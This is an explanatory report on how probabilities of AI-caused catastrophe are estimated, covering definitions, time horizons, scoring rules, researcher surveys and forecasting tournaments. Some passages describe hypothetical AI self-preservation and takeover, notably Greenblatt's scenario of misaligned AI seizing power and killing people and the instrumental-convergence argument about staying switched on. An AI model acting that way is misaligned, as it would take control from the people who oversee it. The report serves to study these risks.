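# Estimating the Probability of an AI-Caused Catastrophe: How the Forecasts Are Made, Argued Over, Used and Communicated

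## What is being forecast, and what a probability means here

The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and, recently, AI models have all given such estimates, which range from far below 1% to above 99%. The estimates vary this much partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions.

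Several forecasts from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its standing panel of AI experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 at 62%. The panel's median for a global AI catastrophe by 2050 was only 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged catastrophic harm within five years at least 10% likely in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. In September, Evan Hubinger, who heads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with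 P(doom)*, 2026).

The three views concern different events, so one person could hold them all at once. Fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage would be enough for the harm event. The global catastrophe requires more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years, which today means over 800 million people. The 272 experts were judging harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or a loss above $100 billion, so an AI-driven financial crash that killed nobody could qualify.

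Hubinger, however, really does disagree with the median expert. If AI kills everyone within a decade, more than 10% of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2050, which meets the panel's definition of a catastrophe. To be consistent, he must therefore give that catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, which is at least five times the median expert's figure.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

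Extinction means that no humans are left, but a forecasting question needs a threshold that someone could check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, set that threshold at a world population under 5,000. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's power over its future. This includes futures in which billions of people live on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems that they can never again overrule. In the main forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

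A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it need not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. If AI permanently seized power without killing anyone, that would be existential but would not meet the 10% definition.

Informal discussion often groups these events under p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The meaning of "x-risk", short for existential risk, also varies. In the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it for extinction by AI alone. The meaning of an estimate can also change when others cite it. Scribner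 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute cites his 25% as a chance of human extinction.

The gap between those two readings depends on what would happen after an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a future in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people now living would die, in expectation, and that human extinction is about 25% likely. He argues that keeping humans alive would take a minute share of such systems' resources, so even a slight motive to spare people might be enough. But killing large numbers of people might help the systems win power in the first place. On his numbers,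 someone who puts AI takeover at 20% should put extinction by that route at 5%, and could honestly report either figure as a p(doom).

### Deadlines and conditions

A forecast's time horizon is the date by which the event must happen to count. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. The expert panel's median probabilities for a global catastrophe caused by AI vary with the time horizon and with the assumed speed of AI progress. "Slow" progress means that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

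| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | No condition | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 125, although the panel and the event are the same.

For any one forecaster, a weighted average connects the conditional figures to the unconditional one:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid) + P(not rapid) × P(catastrophe given not rapid)

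Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% probability, and puts catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 2% otherwise, should report 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Two people who agree on how dangerous rapid progress would be can still report different totals if only one of them expects it. Forecasts can also be conditional on policy. The 272 experts gave their figures for a business-as-usual world. When they assumed pragmatic safety measures, the likelihood stayed above 10% in only a handful of areas, including weapons and cyberattacks, but above 5% in all 24.

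Some well-known estimates have no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median was 10%, against 5% among AI researchers who answered the same question in a 2023 survey. An estimate with no deadline should be at least as high as the same respondent's estimate for 2100, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the respondent is worried about a catastrophe in the next ten years or the next thousand.

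Converting a cumulative probability into a yearly one makes different deadlines comparable. Suppose the risk is the same every year, r, and the probability over n years is P. Humanity gets through all n years with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which must equal 1 − P, so

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For 10% by 2100, counted from 2026, n is 74 and r is about 0.14% a year. Simple division gives nearly the same answer for small probabilities like this one, but it is far too low for large ones. A 90% chance by 2100 is about 3.1% a year, while division would give 1.2%. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year, more than seven times the rate behind 10% by 2100. If that rate held until 2100, the cumulative probability would be about 54%. Small errors in dates can therefore change the implied yearly risk substantially. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly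 but then restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk.

Few forecasters believe the annual risk is constant, though assuming so is convenient. The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from an ensemble of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the ensemble's probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These cumulative probabilities imply an annual risk of roughly 0.11% up to 2030, 0.29% over the following two decades, and 0.14% for the rest of the century.

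People who disagree sharply about the risk by 2100 can give much closer forecasts over a longer period. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In a 2023 study, a group of AI sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, while a group of people worried about AI put it at 25%. Asked about the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Besides extinction, the longer question included a fall of half or more in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. At a constant rate, 0.1% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years. The sceptics' 30% must therefore come from the added outcomes and from a belief, which Karger stressed, that most of the danger lies after 2100.

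### Probability as a degree of belief

An insurer can base a 0.3% chance of a house burning down this year on a long-run frequency, since about three in a thousand similar houses burn down each year. We have no set of similar cases in which to count AI catastrophes. A probability for a one-off event of this kind is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

Betting is the traditional way to give a credence a definite meaning. A person with a credence of 10% regards ten cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Prices can also show that credences are inconsistent. Someone who buys that ticket for ten cents, and pays 95 cents for another that pays a dollar if the event does *not* happen, spends $1.05 and is certain to get back exactly one dollar. By the same logic, a person's credence in extinction cannot consistently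 exceed their credence in existential catastrophe, and their credence in a catastrophe by 2050 cannot exceed their credence in one by 2100.

Nobody would be left to collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. A comparison that doesn't involve money avoids this problem. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event considers it exactly as likely as blindly drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, ten of which are red.

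A probability in this sense is a degree of belief, and the belief need not rest on good evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, put the danger at 10% to 20% in August 2026, and Scribner also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The two remarks are compatible because the figure is a measure of how strongly Hinton believes something, and how much weight other people should give it is a separate question.

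One test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% probability will have happened. This test uses frequencies, but it counts them across a person's forecasts, so no single event needs to be repeated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such records to identify superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Harford explains that Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited for the outcome.

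Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction by waiting to see what happens. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will fit an estimate of 10% almost as well as one of 0.1%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that even on the less extreme question of when AI will reach general human ability, the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. In practice, people judge forecasters of AI catastrophe by their record on other questions.

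### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Researchers therefore use scoring rules, formulas that score a forecaster on the stated probability and the outcome. These rules also reward forecasters for distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

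The commonest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if nothing happens and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event occurs. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone whose credence is 10% can expect an average score of 0.09 by saying 10%, about 0.098 by saying 1%, and 0.13 by saying 30%.

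The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The same 10% forecast scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 if nothing happens and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if the event occurs. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honesty, but it distinguishes much more sharply between small probabilities. If two people put a catastrophe at 1% and at 0.01% and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecast of exactly 0% would score minus infinity. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns probabilities of a few percent or less, where the Brier score hardly separates one forecaster from another.

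### Who makes the estimates

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks, whose median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 5%. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the chance of a severe AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%, a range repeated in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the most widely cited estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), a chance of about 1 in 10 that AI not aligned with human values causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It listed the risk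 of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but gave no probability.

The estimates now come from four sources. Surveyors ask hundreds or thousands of AI researchers a fixed question. Forecasting institutes recruit experts and superforecasters and ask them tightly defined questions, often repeatedly. Individual researchers such as Greenblatt work out their own estimates and publish their reasoning. AI models are the newest source, and people use them in two different ways.

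Kauk gave each of his 241 models a single prompt, without web access, to find out what position current systems state. He doubts that the answers are independent judgments, because the models have probably absorbed published expert polls in training; 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute uses its four-model ensemble as a forecaster because an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary questions in July 2026. The four models' forecasts for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far that skill carries over to less traditional ones, such as conditional forecasts.

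People's answers vary widely even when the wording is the same or nearly the same. On the question that Kauk borrowed, the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, answered a slightly altered version, and their median fell between 40% and 60%. Sarma and colleagues describe similar disagreement about AI progress, where people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

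## What surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists find

A survey's headline figure depends on whom the surveyors invite, what exactly they ask, who replies, and which summary of the answers they publish. Changing any of these can alter the figure a great deal even if nobody changes their mind.

### Early polls

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. He asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, mention this poll before describing their own, in which they asked for probabilities.

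Four groups of experts took part in a survey in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean probability for that outcome was 18% overall, but the highest group mean was four times the lowest.

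| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who want the field to return to building machines with broad human-like ability, made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied. Weighting each group's mean by the number invited instead of the number who replied lowers the overall figure from 18% to about 12%. This correction still assumes that the Greek researchers who ignored the email thought like the 10% who answered it. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the two more worried groups were drawn,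 and they think this familiarity helps explain those groups' higher response rates.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

For the best-known survey, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, rather than mixing hand-picked groups. They found about 20,000 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. They published the results the following January as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and a journal version followed in October 2025.

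The surveyors randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the three groups should differ only by chance.

| What the respondent had to judge | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
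| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For the most generally worded question, the mean answer is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could honestly report either figure as what AI researchers believe, depending on how they choose to pool opinions. The summary "half of researchers give at least 10%" also depends on many people having picked exactly 10%. The preprint sometimes uses "greater than 10%" where it should use "at least 10%", because no more than half of a group can be above its median.

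Every respondent also answered a broader question modelled on the one Müller and Bostrom had used. It assumed the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% of that group gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

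Grace's team had found the same 5% median in 2016 and 2022. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors at two of the same conferences and found a median of only 2% for the extremely bad outcome, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*, a long reply to critics. The 2023 figures reflect opinion less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and should not be quoted as what researchers think today.

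### What the wording does

The answers about loss of control are higher than they should be. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by future AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than the broader event. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a higher mean and a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the broader event. The 2022 medians were also 10% and 5%, and the 2023 gap in means is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

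Adding a deadline, by contrast, made little difference. When the question specified the next 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by less than two points. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger lies in that period, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The effects are much larger for questions about the timing of AI progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming automatable only by 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation could not be automated. The question format also mattered. For the first milestone, respondents who gave probabilities for set years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave years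 for set probabilities implied a 50% chance within 17.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites a still more extreme case from the researchers who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw example odds of other rare events gave far lower answers. This raises the possibility that people write "5%" simply to mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers have more quantitative training than the general public, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. The second point is weaker than it looks, because people who already find the risk large are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

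### The people who did not reply

Survey results suffer from non-response bias if people who decline hold different views from those who accept. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by offering every invitee $50, sending at least four reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had also found that respondents were more often academics and less productive or less cited than non-respondents.

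A more specific worry is that people filled in the survey because they were alarmed about AI. Only 10% of respondents reported having thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also recalculated the extinction figure using only people who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", and the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the headline figure, but it cannot rule out that people who answer surveys about the future differ in subtler ways from those who don't.

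About 1,560 respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up more than 8% of all the researchers with working addresses, so at least that share holds the view even if none of the 85% who didn't answer do. For a majority to hold it, about 49% of those who didn't answer would have to share it, compared with 58% of those who did. The survey therefore establishes that concern is widespread, but only suggests that it is the majority position.

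### Objections to the questions and the sponsors

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had read the questions and found many of them written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

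Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes but not to the three extinction questions, which a respondent who thinks the technology will never arrive can answer with zero. The medians for the extinction questions were no lower than the median for the long-run question. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because the only version that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced the inconsistency described above.

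Dietterich's refusal is an example of opinion affecting who replies. AI Impacts accepts that this happens but argues that it is rare. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. An informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is that high.

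Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the list of invitees for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the people who replied would be junior researchers with fewer emails to answer. The citation figures support her suspicion, but according to the journal version, seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of an extremely bad outcome. The survey's data cannot show how leaving out the ethics conferences affected the results.

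Critics also object to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has received support from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its focus on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Paying respondents would not prevent sponsors from influencing which questions are asked, but critics can check the published questions and anonymised data for distortion in the results.

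### Asking what worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, used an open question instead of asking for probabilities. The team analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% were most worried about aligning and controlling AI, which the team counted as a separate topic. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

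O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. They also argue that Grace's team was wrong to treat researchers as having special insight into the future, and that asking for a probability hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. But the two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, too, false information was the scenario that the largest share of respondents, 86%, considered a substantial or extreme concern. The open question measures what comes to mind first, and an unlikely disaster may rarely do so, however bad. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, values the answers for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk,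 not as predictions.

The two teams also disagree about the response rate to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which O'Donovan's team gives as 7.6% and AI Impacts as 4%. Both figures are correct, but they count different things. O'Donovan's team sent 99,516 invitations. People started 7,595 surveys (7.6%), and the team analysed 4,260 (4.3%). Counting everyone who opened AI Impacts' 2023 survey would similarly raise its response rate from 15% to about 18%.

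### Safety specialists and selection by belief

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees, many of them leaders of safety organisations, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

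The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and did not mention AI. The 25% is therefore not quite a p(doom), although most respondents were probably thinking chiefly of AI. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humans handed over control but human values still shaped events.

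The larger difficulty is selection by belief, since people seldom devote a career to preventing something they consider almost impossible. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into safety work, the safety field will contain 9 people who estimate 2% and 20 who estimate 30%. The median estimate will then be 30% in the safety field and 2% among all 1,000 researchers, even though nobody in the safety field has any evidence that the others lack.

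The organisers also chose whom to invite to the summit. A critic complained that they had drawn mainly on one intellectual circle and then circulated essays by some of its most prominent members before polling the attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had largely determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Either way, the survey is a reasonable guide to this group's beliefs but a poor guide to expert opinion in general.

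Safety specialists may give high figures because they have studied the arguments longest, so selection does not show that they are wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined how much familiarity with the arguments matters. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Their answers split them into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

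The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining such concepts.

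His data fit that conclusion, but they fit the reverse explanation equally well, since people who already take the danger seriously have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. Opinion among the other respondents was mixed, which may be the more robust finding. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

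### The Delphi study and its low threshold for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by Alexander Saeri and colleagues in June 2026, reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each area of risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the five years to 2030. The panel's probability of catastrophe is the average number of points given to the top level.

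Of the 18 areas that reached 10% under business as usual, the highest were AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), and weapons and cyberattacks (21%). Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10% with these measures, while AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones fell by eight points to 9%. The study did not specify the safety measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

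These figures include catastrophes that fall short of extinction. The threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Extinction would also cross it, so each figure is an upper limit on the chance of extinction by that route, and the true chance could be far lower. If one in a thousand catastrophes from dangerous capabilities killed everyone, the 21.5% chance of such a catastrophe would imply about a 0.02% chance of extinction. The 12% for environmental harm, where one expert pointed to the energy that large models consume, suggests that many of the experts had something well short of extinction in mind.

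Combining the areas' figures as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because the areas overlap. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But if every catastrophe in the other areas were also one in the area with the highest figure, the combined chance would be that area's 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the combined probability, and their answers are not enough to calculate it.

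The rounds of feedback help clear up misunderstandings, but they don't change who is on the panel. Some experts had volunteered through a public form, and each expert rated only the areas they claimed to know, so as few as 34 people rated one area. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that specialists may be especially concerned about their own subjects.

### What the surveys can establish

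The most recent researcher survey concerns policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Because the questions differ, the size of any change in opinion is unclear. Researchers' policy preferences also don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% may consider that ample reason to slow down, while a colleague at 20% may oppose a slowdown because less careful developers would take the lead.

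Surveys are good at testing claims about opinion. AI Impacts points out that its results refute the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk of extinction seriously, even if the individual guesses are unreliable. Repeating the same questions can also show how opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

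It is unclear whether 5% is close to the right number. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and recommend using the results alongside other evidence. AI Impacts adds that governments must act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

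Averaging many guesses cancels out errors in different directions, but not errors that respondents share, however large the sample. With 1,321 answers to the most general extinction question, the standard error of the mean, which measures the uncertainty due to chance in who answered, is about 0.6 percentage points. Rewording the question to mention loss of control raised the mean by 3.2 percentage points.

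## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels find

Forecasting tournaments require more deliberation than surveys, which people can answer quickly. Participants spend weeks on the same questions, write out their reasons, read other people's and revise their answers, and the organisers pay those who do best. The Forecasting Research Institute has run several such projects since 2022. We have learned a good deal from them about why informed people disagree over the risk from AI, but less about who is right.

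### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but this is inconsistent with the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists. The rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

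The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued over them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for rationales that persuaded other people and made those people's forecasts more accurate.

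These were the final medians for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability for 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The ratio is larger for earlier deadlines. The medians for extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, although both groups considered it very unlikely.

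In each group, the extinction median for 2100 is roughly a fifth or a quarter of the catastrophe median. This suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and much less about how likely a catastrophe was to kill everyone. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

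In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 AI systems would be cheap and could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% among the same people in the tournament, and the AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar concludes that assuming such AI makes superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts.

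That conclusion is not well supported, because the two questions differed. The tournament figures are for extinction by AI, but the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and named no cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The higher answers may therefore reflect the broader question rather than the assumption about AI.

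### Reciprocal scoring

Because forecasters in 2022 could not be rewarded in time for being right about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. This method rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions came. A participant who believed the risk was 12% but expected the superforecasters' median to be 2% would do best by predicting 2% for the superforecasters.

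The method assumes that people who can predict what other careful thinkers will conclude are also good judges of the question itself. Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. There is not yet enough evidence to know whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of disaster. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all the superforecasters. If reciprocal scores predict long-range accuracy, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates more.

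This evidence is weaker than it appears. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so their median is one person's answer. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers; the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may just know one another's habits. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so a participant who puts extinction at 40% will probably guess too high for both groups and lose points, even if 40% is a reasonable estimate of the risk.

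### Why the debate changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasion. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant reported spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were hard to remember. This participant's teammates were mostly a dozen people with anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls, because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated subjects. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so many of the people who were supposed to persuade others had left.

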